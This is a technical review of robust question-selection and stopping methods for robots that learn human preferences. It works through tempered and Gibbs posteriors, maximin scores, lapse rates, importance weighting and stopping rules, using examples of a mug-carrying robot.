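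For question S, d(w) is 0.320 bits under both rewards, so the score doesn't depend on the odds between them. For Z it is 0.208 bits if the owner wants smoothness and 0.415 if the owner wants speed. Suppose the right odds could lie anywhere between 40:60 and 60:40, which corresponds to an ε of 0.029 bits. The robust gain is then still 0.320 for S but 0.6 × 0.208 + 0.4 × 0.415 = 0.291 for Z. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at 0.308 for S and 0.281 for Z. The method therefore favours S more strongly than ordinary information gain does. Go and Isaac give a similar example with two blood tests, in which a cautious doctor should choose the test that errs equally often in both directions.

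Their preference task has one unknown number and a range of possible questions. They picked an alternative starting distribution with a divergence of 0.2 from the original and calculated the scores under both. The robust score stayed below both curves of ordinary information gain, which confirms that the formula works as a lower bound in this case. It was also highest for a different question, but they didn't simulate any answers, so the test doesn't show whether asking that question leads to better learning.

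The paper's other experiments use the robust score to correct numerical errors. Estimates of information gain from too few samples can be much too high for some questions, and the robust score lowers them by giving more weight to the low values. In a simulated trial that divided participants between two groups, an ε of 0.1 improved the worst estimates without making the good ones worse. In the preference task, the same ε overcorrected and pushed the estimate below the true gain, when it should lie above it. Go and Isaac have no general rule for choosing ε. They write down a version that allows for errors in the likelihood by varying the joint distribution of rewards and answers, but they do not explore it.

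### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the learner interprets answers as well as how it scores questions. In place of the likelihood they use a loss, a number that says how badly a reward fits an answer. The update becomes

P_ω(w | q) ∝ P(w) · exp(−ω · loss(w, q))

Statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior. The learning rate ω sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and ω is 1, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. With the same loss and an ω below 1, it is a tempered posterior, in which each likelihood is raised to the power ω.

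The matching score, the Gibbs expected information gain, averages how far each possible answer would move this posterior:

Gibbs gain(Q) = Σ_q v(q) · KL(P_ω(w | q) ‖ P(w))

The weight v(q) is the average of exp(−ω · loss(w, q)) over the rewards, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The weights express how much the experimenter trusts each answer and are not predictions. An answer that fits every reward badly has little influence on the choice of question.

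At ω = 0.5 with the logarithmic loss, the Gibbs gain is 0.097 bits for S and 0.308 for Z. Without tempering, an answer to S multiplies the odds by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. Tempering reduces this to about 2.1, so S loses most of its value. Z keeps almost all of its value because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a pick of the slow path eliminates the speed hypothesis even after tempering.

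In most problems the learner has to estimate the Gibbs gain from samples. Barlas and colleagues draw simulated outcomes from the ordinary model and reweight them to match the loss. The estimate becomes less reliable as the model and the loss differ more. In their regression example with a tempered likelihood, 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of about 9,700 at ω = 0.8 and about 3,200 at ω = 0.4.

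One of the four problems that Barlas and colleagues simulated resembles preference learning. In each of ten questions, a simulated person compares two baskets of three goods and rates the strength of their preference from 0 to 1. Barlas and colleagues either shifted 40% of the answers down the scale or made the answers four or ten times as noisy as the model assumed. They report low prediction error for the Gibbs method with ω = 0.6 in both cases, and when the model was right. With this method, the ten questions took about 2 hours and 14 minutes of computing on eight processor cores, against 2 hours and 3 minutes with ordinary information gain and 1 hour and 20 minutes with random questions. All three are far too slow for someone waiting for the next question. A question with only two possible answers takes much less computing, because the robot can sum over both answers exactly.

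The method handled outliers best with weighted score matching, a loss that gives less influence to measurements far from the expected value. In a drug-concentration problem with a wrong model, this loss did better with Gibbs gain than with ordinary information gain or random selection, so the improvement did not come only from the more robust update. The tempered likelihood did poorly in the same setting, and its predictions got worse as data accumulated. Barlas and colleagues attribute this to an unsuitable ω of 0.2.

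Score matching needs the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the measurement. A choice between two videos has no such derivative, so preference learners need the tempered likelihood or another loss that works for discrete answers. The learning rate is also hard to set, because few methods exist for choosing it before any data arrive. Barlas and colleagues set it separately for each problem. In one case they based it on knowing that half the measurements would be outliers, which a designer in practice wouldn't know.

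### A game against a misleading world

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive both the score and the update from a single worst-case argument. They imagine a game between the learner and an adversary who controls how rewards and answers really go together:

1. The learner chooses a question, or a random rule for choosing one.
2. The adversary sees the choice and replaces the model's joint distribution of rewards and answers, P(w, q), with another distribution, r(w, q). Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P must stay within a fixed budget, ρ.
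3. The learner sees the answer and updates as well as anyone could who knew r. The payoff is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, compared with the starting distribution.

The learner looks for a question whose value stays high even when the adversary changes the likelihood as harmfully as its budget allows. Without a budget, the adversary could make the answers independent of the reward, and no question would teach the learner anything.

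To solve the game, Abdulsamad and colleagues turn the budget into a price. For each question the adversary minimises

KL(r(w, q) ‖ P(w) r(q)) + c · KL(r(w, q) ‖ P(w, q))

The left-hand term is the learner's payoff. The other term charges the adversary c for each unit of distortion. The solution depends on α = c/(1 + c), which lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

score_α(Q) = α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ_q [Σ_w P(w) · P(q | Q, w)^α]^(1/α)

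This quantity is Sibson's α-mutual information, which Robin Sibson introduced in 1969. The adversary's best distribution also determines what the learner should believe after answer q:

r(w | q) ∝ P(w) · P(q | Q, w)^α

This is the same tempered posterior that Barlas and colleagues obtain by choosing a loss. Here it follows from the game, so a learner that expects the worst case should temper its updates with the same α that it uses to score questions.

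At α = 0.5, c = 1, so the score is the payoff plus the distortion. The table shows the game for the two questions.

| | Question S | Question Z |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of the first path, if the owner wants smoothness or speed | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.5, 0 |
| The same chances after the adversary's move | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.29, 0 |
| Information that remains (bits) | 0.097 | 0.165 |
| Distortion (bits) | 0.081 | 0.064 |
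| Score (bits) | 0.178 | 0.228 |

The robust score prefers Z, reversing the order given by ordinary information gain. For values of α close to 1, Abdulsamad and colleagues give an approximation that explains why. In natural-log units, it is

score_α(Q) ≈ gain(Q) − (1 − α)/2 · Var[log(P(w | q) / P(w))]

The score subtracts a penalty for questions whose benefit varies a lot. An answer to S misleads the robot 18% of the time, and the probability of the true reward then falls from 50% to 18%. With Z, it falls to 33% at worst, when an owner who wants smoothness picks the faster path. The variance of the benefit is more than twice as large for S as for Z, and the order of the two questions already reverses at a value of α between 0.93 and 0.94.

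For a preference query with two answers, the formula is no harder to compute than ordinary information gain. For each answer, the robot raises the predicted probabilities to the power α, averages them over its sample of rewards, and raises the average to the power 1/α. It then adds the two results. After the person answers, it multiplies each reward's weight by the α-th power of the answer's likelihood under that reward.

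When there are too many outcomes to sum over, the robot has to estimate each question's score by simulation. The question with the highest estimate then tends to be one whose score the simulation has overestimated. Abdulsamad and colleagues instead draw the question at random, with higher probabilities for questions with higher estimated scores. In a regression problem with ten unknowns, this reduced the average shortfall from the best possible score from 0.327 to 0.077 with 16 outer samples, and from 0.282 to 0.018 with 256.

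### What α means and when to choose it

α expresses how far the designer trusts the human model. At α = 0.9, the adversary pays nine units for each unit of distortion and changes little. At α = 0.2 it pays a quarter of a unit. As α approaches 1, the score becomes ordinary information gain. As it approaches 0, the scores of all questions fall to zero, provided that no answer is impossible under the model.

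The designer has to set α before there are any answers to learn it from, because α determines the first question. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat it as a subjective choice, like the starting distribution, and describe adjusting it during data collection as an open problem. Tuning it on answers to questions the robot selected would also be risky, because a wrong reward can fit those answers well, as smoothness did in the laptop example. It would be better to tune α on audit answers from earlier owners.

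Abdulsamad and colleagues tested two kinds of wrong model, each in 10,000 simulated experiments. In a regression, the real noise produced more extreme values than the assumed normal distribution. In a trial with two groups, the success counts varied more than the assumed binomial distribution allows. The ordinary posterior was clearly overconfident in both, and its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Lowering α brought this rate closer to the intended one. The table gives the typical error in the estimates.

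| Problem | Random questions, α = 1 | Random questions, best α | Chosen questions, α = 1 | Chosen questions, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.682 | 0.462 | 0.257 | 0.247 |
| Two-group trial | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

In the regression, choosing the measurements well mattered far more than tempering, which reduced the error by only about 4% when the measurements were already well chosen. In the two-group trial, choosing the group sizes barely helped without tempering, and a tempered posterior with random group sizes did better than ordinary optimal design. The best α differed between the two problems, and the experimenters could identify it only because they knew the true values.

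A cautious criterion can spread the questions less widely than ordinary information gain does. In a trial with 100 participants, ordinary information gain put 41 in one group and 59 in the other. For α of about 0.15 or less, the robust score put all 100 in the same group. This allocation gave a lower average error than the more even split chosen by an early version of the Gibbs score, but it provided no data about the other group.

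### Why an impossible answer stays impossible

Question Z does well under the robust score because the human model gives one answer a probability of zero. The adversary could reduce the 50% chance of the slow path to 29%, but it couldn't give an owner who wants speed any chance of picking that path. Kullback–Leibler divergence contains the logarithm of r(w, q)/P(w, q), which is infinite when P is zero and r is not, so no finite budget lets the adversary give a positive probability to an answer that the model excludes.

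The problem is clearer in an extreme case, where the model predicts that an owner who wants smoothness always picks the first path and an owner who wants speed always picks the second. The robust score is then exactly 1 bit, the maximum, at every α, so it stays just as high however little the designer trusts the model.

The Boltzmann rule never gives a probability of exactly zero, but this hardly helps. If β times the difference in reward is about 14, the rule gives the worse option a one-in-a-million chance. Replacing the zero with that number still leaves Z with a robust score of 0.228. People misclick, lose concentration or mix up two videos far more often than once in a million answers. The owner might also pick the slow path because it stays farther from the laptop. The robot would then almost rule out the speed hypothesis after one answer.

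The designer can prevent this by changing the model so that every answer has a realistic probability. One way is to add a lapse rate, ℓ, the share of questions that the person answers at random whatever they want:

P_lapse(q | Q, w) = (1 − ℓ) · P(q | Q, w) + ℓ/2

With a lapse rate of 4%, every answer has a probability of at least 2%, so no single answer can multiply the odds between two rewards by more than 49. The table compares the scores for S and Z with and without lapses.

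| Score (bits) | S | Z | S with 4% lapses | Z with 4% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain | 0.320 | 0.311 | 0.293 | 0.256 |
| Robust gain, odds from 40:60 to 60:40 | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.293 | 0.243 |
| Gibbs gain, ω = 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.308 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Maximin score, α = 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.152 |

Under the maximin score, S overtakes Z once the lapse rate exceeds about 2.5%. At a lapse rate of 4%, Z's Gibbs gain falls by more than half but stays above S's, so the ranking still depends on the criterion. S isn't necessarily the better question. The lapse rate is only meant to keep an unrealistic zero from determining the choice.

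Allowing for lapses also corrects how the robot interprets answers, and does so better than tempering. In the earlier example, where the owner picked the upright mug nine times out of ten, a robot that assumed a β of 9.2 ended with odds of 10 to 1 against the hypothesis that tilt matters. With a 4% lapse rate, the same ten answers give odds of about 17 to 1 in its favour. Tempering at α = 0.5 still leaves the odds at about 3 to 1 against, because it weakens the nine good answers along with the bad one.

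The designer can estimate the lapse rate by including a few questions with obvious answers and counting the mistakes. Setting the rate too high makes the robot learn more slowly, while setting it to zero means that one mistaken answer can cause lasting errors in the robot's estimate of the person's preferences.

### Whether a robust score can find a missing feature

In the laptop example, ordinary information gain gave no value to question C, whose two paths differed only in their distance from the laptop, because both rewards predicted 50% for each path. All three of the alternatives also value it at zero:

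- **Robust gain:** every reward predicts the same answers, so d(w) is zero for each of them, and no change in the starting odds can raise the average.
- **Gibbs gain:** with a loss based on the likelihood, both rewards fit each answer equally well. The posterior stays where it was, and the divergence from the starting distribution is zero.
- **Maximin score:** the adversary can leave the model unchanged at no cost, and the payoff is then zero.

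Adding lapses makes no difference, because a 50% prediction stays at 50%.

The robust gain and the maximin score can never exceed ordinary information gain, since both take the worst case over a set that includes the robot's own model. They protect the robot from questions that might teach it less than it expects, but they don't favour questions that would teach it more, such as those that expose a missing feature. Although the adversary's budget includes worlds in which the owner protects the laptop, each question is scored only in its worst world, which is never one where a seemingly useless question turns out to be valuable.

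Better predictions of the answers wouldn't solve this by themselves. Barlas and colleagues describe an earlier method by Overstall and colleagues that averages over answers from a separate, more flexible distribution instead of the learner's model. Even if that distribution predicted the owner's answers perfectly, the laptop question would still score zero if the score measured only how far the answers shift the robot's estimate between speed and smoothness. The robot needs either a hypothesis under which the answer matters, such as an extra reward term that can depend on the laptop's position, or a reason to ask other than expected information, such as how often the situation comes up in use.

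The published experiments don't contradict this. Barlas and colleagues state that they studied outliers and wrong noise, not errors in the form of the model. In both tests by Abdulsamad and colleagues, the model was right about the average outcome and wrong only about the spread. An owner who protects the laptop consistently departs from the model in one direction. With tempering at α = 0.5, each "smooth" answer from such an owner multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, so the robot needs a lead of six such answers instead of three to reach odds of 729 to 1 on the same wrong reward.

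## Question criteria that keep the sample representative

The robust criteria change the weight of each answer and the score of each question, but none of them gives the robot with the mug a reason to test what its human model leaves out. Other remedies are meant to keep the sample of questions similar to the situations in which the robot will act, so that the answers lead to the reward that fits those situations best.

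In the home described earlier, the smooth path passes closer to the laptop in three of four situations (question B) and farther from it in the fourth (question A). Speed is the best-fitting reward in this home, but a robot that asks only question A settles on smoothness.

### Mixing in random questions

The simplest remedy is to draw a fixed share of the questions at random from the situations of use and choose the rest by information gain. This loses little information at first. At even odds, the robot expects to gain 0.531 bits from A and an average of 0.341 bits from a random question, so making one question in five random lowers the expected gain by about 7%.

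Choosing a small share of the questions at random doesn't by itself change the conclusion. With a fifth of the questions random, 85% are still A and 15% are B, and the answers favour smoothness by an average of 1.9 bits per question. The answers would favour speed only if more than 82% of the questions were random. But even a small random share makes it possible to check the model and reweight the answers.

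### Reweighting the answers

Importance weighting makes an answer count for less if the robot over-sampled its question:

weight(Q) = share of Q in use / share of Q among the questions asked

The robot raises the likelihood of each answer to the power of its weight. Unlike in a tempered posterior, the power differs between questions and can exceed one. When a fifth of the questions are chosen at random, an answer to A gets a weight of 0.25/0.85 = 0.29 and an answer to B gets 0.75/0.15 = 5. The weighted answers favour speed by an average of 0.57 bits per question, the same as if every question were chosen at random.

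| Random share | A and B per 100 questions | Weight of an answer to B | Unweighted answers favour | Random answers that 100 weighted ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5 and 7.5 | 10 | Smoothness | 13 |
| 20% | 85 and 15 | 5 | Smoothness | 26 |
| 50% | 62.5 and 37.5 | 2 | Smoothness | 63 |
| 100% | 25 and 75 | 1 | Speed | 100 |

The last column gives the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. At a random share of 20%, 100 answers have an effective sample size of 26, hardly more than the 20 random answers they include. The other 80 add so little because the robot asks all of those questions about the rarer situation.

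With only ten questions, this robot also has a 20% chance of never asking B, and no weight can make up for a missing answer. A weight of 5 counts one answer as five, so the posterior will be overconfident unless the designer scales the weights down, for example until they add up to the effective sample size.

The random share also limits how large the weights can get. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, study the same device in numerical integration. If a share α of the sample comes from the target distribution, no weight exceeds 1/α, and the variance per draw is at most

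(1/α) · [σ² + (1 − α)μ²]

where σ² is the variance with purely random sampling and μ is the average that the sample has to estimate. He and Owen also advise taking a fixed number of draws from each source, which never increases the variance. For the robot, this means making exactly one question in five random instead of leaving the number to chance.

In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) study a learner that sees possible questions one at a time, asks each with some probability p, and weights the answer by 1/p. They prove that if p never falls below a fixed minimum m, the learner converges to the best hypothesis on any finite list, even if all of them are wrong. In the worst case it needs 2/m² times as many answers as a learner that chooses questions at random, which is 50 times as many when m is 0.2. In their experiments, the method needed substantially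 fewer answers than random selection.

One version of the method sets p by how much the remaining hypotheses' predictions differ on a question. It has the same weakness as information gain, because smoothness and speed make exactly the same prediction for question C, so p would be zero.

A robot that picks from a fixed list without repeating questions needs slightly different weights. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive them for the m-th of M questions from a list of N:

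weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/[(N − m + 1) · p] − 1)

Here p is the probability with which the learner picked that question from those left on the list. Suppose the robot will ask 20 of 100 questions, with a fifth of its picks made at random. The answer to its first question gets a weight of 0.2 if that question was the top-scoring one and 4.2 if it was any other. The correction requires every remaining question to have some chance of being picked, and making a share of the picks at random ensures this under any criterion.

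In linear regression, these weights brought the predictions close to the best achievable after only a few measurements. In neural networks of about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the weights made predictions slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that such networks overfit, and that the bias from selecting unusual examples partly cancels the overfitting. A reward with four weights is more like the linear regression. The size of the model's error also matters. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), Sugiyama found in 2005 that active learning can tolerate minor misspecification and that importance weighting helps with larger errors.

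The designer still has to choose the random share. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate it from data in a related problem, where a researcher wants a population average but can collect only some of the answers. They collect an initial batch, use it to estimate where their predictive model errs, and choose the mixture of random and uncertainty-based sampling with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in that estimate. They tested this on survey data about approval of Joe Biden's messaging in the 2020 election. When the predictive model had little training data, uncertainty-based sampling was less precise than random sampling, and the mixture was more precise than either. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and the initial batch counts toward the limit on answers. A robot that can ask only 20 questions has little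 data for estimating the share.

### How two errors can add up or offset each other

Weighting moves the learner towards the best-fitting reward but can't reduce that reward's own error. Tang and colleagues analyse what else the choice of questions can affect. Let f* be the true average outcome, f̄ the best-fitting predictor in the learner's set, and f̂ the predictor it has learned. Averaged over the situations of use,

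E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The terms on the right are the misspecification bias, the estimation error, and an interaction between the two. No choice of questions can change the misspecification bias. The interaction is positive when the errors point in the same direction, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, and negative when they point in opposite directions, which they call de-amplification.

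The earlier two-camera example shows all three terms. The true percentages are 95% from the side and 65% from above, and the best single prediction for an equal mix is 80%. A learner that asked nine in ten of its questions from the side predicts 92%.

| | Side view | View from above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification bias | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Estimation error | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
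| Interaction | −0.0360 | +0.0360 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | 0.0369 |

The errors offset each other in the side view and add up in the view from above, and their interaction averages to zero. The average is always zero when the predictor is linear in its parameters and "best" means the lowest squared error. In other models the average can be negative, but it can at most cancel the estimation error, because no predictor in the set has a lower average error than f̄.

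Tang and colleagues' main theorem seems to reverse the sign, because its upper bound on the error falls as the interaction rises. When the interaction is negative, the bound has the form

error in use ≤ C · (B² + K/n − 2Â)

Here n is the number of answers, B is the largest misspecification error, and C is the largest ratio of a question's share in use to its share in training. K depends on the range of outcomes, the number of predictors in the set and the confidence required. Â is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*). When Â is positive, √3 replaces the 2 and K is smaller.

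The sign can differ because the decomposition is an exact equation about the situations of use, while the theorem is an upper bound that averages the product over the training questions. The minus sign comes from the step in the proof that limits how far chance could have distorted the training results. That limit depends on (f̂ − f̄)², which equals

[(f̂ − f*)² − (f̄ − f*)²] − 2(f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*)

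The term in brackets is the learned predictor's excess error. For a given excess error, a larger product means that the estimation error is smaller and chance can have less effect, so the bound is tighter. This doesn't mean that a larger product causes a lower error.

In the camera example, Â is −0.0144 because most training questions came from the view where the errors offset each other. The learner's predictions moved closer to the truth on the kind of questions it asked and further from it on others. With plenty of answers, Â can't be positive, because the learned predictor then fits the training questions at least as well as f̄ does.

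### The R-I and R-IDeA criteria

From this analysis Tang and colleagues derive two scores. R-I stands for "representative and informative":

R-I(Q) = gain(Q) · [1 − λ · MMD(past questions and Q, use) / MMD(past questions, use)]

The gain is ordinary expected information gain. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two samples differ and is zero when they match. The ratio is below 1 if adding Q makes the questions more like the situations of use, and λ sets how much the ratio affects the score. At λ = 0, the score is the gain alone.

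Suppose the robot has asked A once and the owner picked the smooth path. If the robot treats A and B as wholly dissimilar, asking A again leaves the mismatch with the owner's home unchanged, while asking B reduces it to a third. At λ = 1, A scores zero and B scores 0.07 bits, so the robot asks B. At λ = 0.25, it asks A again. The choice switches at about λ = 0.6. Question C would score zero at any λ, however common it was in the home, because R-I multiplies the gain, which is zero for C.

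R-IDeA adds a factor for de-amplification:

R-IDeA(Q) = R-I(Q) · DeA(Q), with DeA(Q) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(|f̂(Q) − g(Q)| − τ)/κ])

The learner doesn't know f̄, so it uses the predictor g in its place. It trains g to fit the answers so far, with a penalty wherever g comes within τ of f̂. DeA is one half when the gap between g and f̂ equals τ and approaches 1 as the gap grows, and κ sets how sharply it rises. Tang and colleagues used κ = 1, which would hardly affect a preference learner because two probabilities differ by at most 1, so with τ = 0.5 DeA would stay between 0.38 and 0.62.

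DeA measures the size of the gap but not its direction. In the camera example, f̂ is 12 percentage points above f̄ in both views, so with a perfect g both views would get the same factor, even though the errors offset each other in one and add up in the other. Tang and colleagues present a proof that a large enough gap guarantees errors in the same direction, but the proof doesn't hold in general. If f̄ is 1 below the truth and f̂ is 10 above f̄, the gap is large but the errors are in opposite directions.

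### Three tests with wrong models

Tang and colleagues compared both scores with random selection and ordinary information gain in three simulations.

| Task | What the model got wrong | Measurements | Where R-IDeA did worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A straight line for a curve | 10 | λ = 0.25, with a more complex curve |
| Locating two sound sources | Source strength and background level | 30 | λ = 1 |
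| Timing blood samples after a drug dose | Two absorption routes instead of one | 10 | λ = 0.25 |

With well-chosen settings, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three. In the regression, R-I came next, ahead of random selection and information gain. R-IDeA did about as well there with g as with the true f̄. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the model got worse. When the model was correct, all the methods ended with similar errors in the regression, however unrepresentative their samples were.

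Representativeness can't fully explain how well the methods performed. In the source and drug tasks, R-IDeA performed best with the least representative sample of all the methods. In the source task, information gain and R-I chose samples that became more representative over time, but both methods' errors rose slightly.

Tang and colleagues attribute R-IDeA's improvement to de-amplification, but they report the prediction error and the mismatch between samples, not the interaction. De-amplification, at least in the decomposition's sense, can't explain the improvement in the regression, because the interaction averages to zero for any straight line. R-IDeA must have reduced the estimation error there. A simpler possibility is that DeA works as a disagreement score. It favours measurements on which two predictors trained on the same data differ, and these are the measurements whose answers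 the data don't yet settle.

Choosing τ and λ is a practical obstacle because Tang and colleagues have no method for setting either in advance. The best τ was 0.5 in the regression but 10 in the drug task with λ = 1. None of the three tasks involved preference questions.

### Aiming at behaviour instead of parameters

Information gain values every reduction in uncertainty about the weights, including those that would never change what the robot does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead let the designer supply a measure f(w, w′) of how similarly two rewards behave. Their criterion picks the question after which two rewards drawn from the posterior should be most alike:

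score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)]

The averages are taken over the current posterior, so the robot doesn't have to draw a new sample for each possible answer. If f is the logarithm of the new posterior probability of w, the score selects the same question as information gain.

Ellis and colleagues tried three measures. One asks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of questions from the situations of use. Another compares how they rank a set of trajectories. The third, called EPIC, is a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best behaviour. The tests all involved learning in one setting and using the reward in another:

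- **Synthetic trajectories:** the reward had 15 features, and 10 of them were distributed differently in use.
- **Feeding a patient:** the robot learned where to hold a spoon with one model of simulated arm and had to apply this to another.
- **Reddit comments:** the learner inferred a standard of writing quality from a forum for veterinary questions and applied it to a philosophy forum.

The new criteria beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The criterion that matched the measure of success usually did best, but on the Reddit comments the answer-prediction criterion also did best on the ranking measure.

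These experiments don't test what happens when the model of the person is wrong. The simulated people answered by the Boltzmann rule, which the learner also assumed, and about 95% of their answers agreed with their rewards. The method explicitly assumes that some reward in the set comes close to reproducing the person's answers. The experiments also didn't include a comparison with random questions.

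The laptop example suggests that the new aim gives no protection. Let f be 1 if two rewards are the same and 0 if they differ. At even odds, the expected similarity is 0.5 before any question, 0.82 after A, 0.68 after B and 0.5 after C. The robot again asks A, and A also beats B at any other odds. Including B among the situations in which the robot compares rewards doesn't change this. The measure determines what the robot tries to learn about the owner's home, but the robot can still ask about other situations and rely on the human model to apply the answer to the home.

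The criterion does avoid wasted questions. If smoothness and speed led to the same motion everywhere in the home, the robot would not need to distinguish them, and the designer could ask random questions instead.

### Choosing a remedy

| Problem | What to try | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise level | Calibrate β on random questions; if doubt remains, use a tempered posterior with the maximin or Gibbs score | A single β can't describe noise that varies between questions |
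| Missing feature | Ask random questions, look for a pattern in the errors and add the feature | Until then, weighting only selects the least bad of the wrong rewards |
| Different situations in use, sound human model | Use the criterion of Ellis and colleagues | It relies on the model to transfer the answers |
| Different situations in use, doubtful human model | Ask a share of the questions in the situations of use and weight the answers | Weighting fails for situations the robot can't ask about |

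A noise level that is right for random questions may be wrong for selected ones. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues that when language models stand in for human judges, selection can expose errors that cancel out over the reference mix of comparisons. The designer should therefore check the calibration on both random and selected questions.

When training and use differ, the designer should also compare any selection rule with random questions before relying on it. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that, for two common types of model, random selection did as well as or better than choosing the most uncertain cases when predicting the formation energy of materials outside the training range. If a robot can't ask about some situations, it should leave the choices in those situations to the owner.

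## Deciding when to stop asking

A robot that is still asking questions may still discover that its model of the person is wrong. Once it stops, it acts on what it has concluded. Most stopping rules use the same model that chose the questions and interpreted the answers, so an error in the model can also make the robot stop asking before the answers reveal the error.

### How a wrong model ends the questioning

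Suppose the robot only needs to learn whether the owner wants the mug to pass in front of the laptop or behind it. It starts at even odds and repeats the question with new videos until it is 95% confident. It assumes that each answer matches the owner's real wish 90% of the time, but the videos are hard to judge, so the real figure is 60%.

As before, each answer multiplies the odds by 9. A lead of one answer is not enough, but a lead of two makes the robot 98.8% confident, so it stops as soon as one option is two answers ahead.

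If the answers are really right with probability p, and the robot stops at a lead of k, then

chance of error = 1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^k]

average number of questions = k · (1 − 2 · chance of error) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and k = 2, the robot is wrong 31% of the time and asks 3.8 questions on average. The table compares it with two other learners that face the same owner.

| Learner | Factor per answer | Lead needed for 95% | Error it claims | Real error | Average questions |
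|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 90% | 9 | 2 | 1.2% | 31% | 3.8 |
| Assumes 90%, tempered by one half | 3 | 3 | 3.6% | 23% | 8.1 |
| Knows the real 60% | 1.5 | 8 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 37 |

Tempering helps, but a power of one half tempers far too little here. The designer would need a power of about 0.18 to match the right model, and could find that number only by measuring how reliable the owner is.

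The answers often give the robot no reason for doubt. In 52% of runs, the first two answers agree and the robot immediately stops asking. It reaches the wrong conclusion exactly as often in those runs as in longer ones.

### What the common rules depend on

| Rule | The robot stops when | Does stopping depend on the human model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | It has asked a set number of questions | No, though its conclusion does | The number may be far too low or too high |
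| Posterior confidence | One conclusion passes a set probability | Yes | An overconfident model stops it early |
| Information gain below cost | No question promises to gain more than it costs | Yes, for both the posterior and the predicted answers | Questions that would expose the model can score zero |
| Stable predictions | Its recent predictions agree with one another | Indirectly, because the model produces the predictions | Wrong predictions can be stable too |
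| Error on held-out answers | It predicts enough unused random answers correctly | No | It needs many answers |

*Fixed budgets* are common in research. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that stops after a set number of rounds, and the experiments on active learning bias all ended after a set number of questions. Ishibashi and Hino (2021) object in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* that designers rarely know the right number in advance. A fixed budget is also less efficient when the model is right. If the robot always asked 37 questions about the laptop and went with the majority, it would be wrong about 11% of the time. The learner that knows the real 60% also asks 37 questions on average but is wrong 3.8% of the time, because it stops early in clear cases and asks more questions in close ones.

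*Confidence rules* can fail even when the learner revises its estimate of the person's reliability as it goes. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated people who compare options by ratio, for example by rating one option three times as good as another. The system looks for the best option and accepts one whose value is at most 5% below it. It stops when the following bound on the chance of a larger loss falls to 10%:

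bound = Σ_j F(−[x_leader − x_j + δ] / (s · √R_j))

The sum runs over the leader's rivals. The x's are the estimated logarithms of the options' values, and δ is 0.051 for a tolerance of 5%. R_j is large when the answers so far link rival j only loosely to the leader. s is the estimated size of the person's errors, and F is the cumulative distribution of Student's t. Halving s makes every rival look twice as far behind. With plenty of answers, this makes a rival's chance of beating the leader by more than the tolerance appear to be about 0.1% when it is really 6.7%.

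The system starts from an assumed s and corrects it as answers arrive. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek assumed 0.6 and the real value was 0.5, between 7.6% and 9.5% of the runs that the bound stopped had a loss above the tolerance. When they assumed 0.3, between 17.1% and 17.7% did, because the system stopped before it had corrected the assumption.

With the cautious setting, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the extra comparisons allowed, but it did only modestly better than a fixed budget of at least the same average length. Across both settings, the rule found the best option significantly more often in three of 12 cases, all three with very consistent judgments. The fixed budget was never significantly better.

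*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) assumes that people never answer wrongly. Its method rules out every utility function that contradicts an answer and stops when the remaining set is small enough. If a person errs on 5% of questions, there is a 40% chance that ten answers have eliminated the true function. The set keeps shrinking even then, so the method can still stop as if it had succeeded. Stopping sooner can also give worse results, as in *VISTA* (2026), where a standard-error rule ended a survey earlier than the paper's own rule but kept far less of the benefit.

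*Stable predictions* require no extra answers. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, have successive models predict the labels of 2,000 examples that nobody needs to label. They measure agreement with the kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

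Learning stops when the average agreement over the last three pairs of models reaches 0.99. On 11 text-processing tasks, this took an average of 2,152 labels, compared with 28,509 for labelling everything, and the average accuracy score was about the same. But Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker note that the method provides no way to check whether the predictions are correct.

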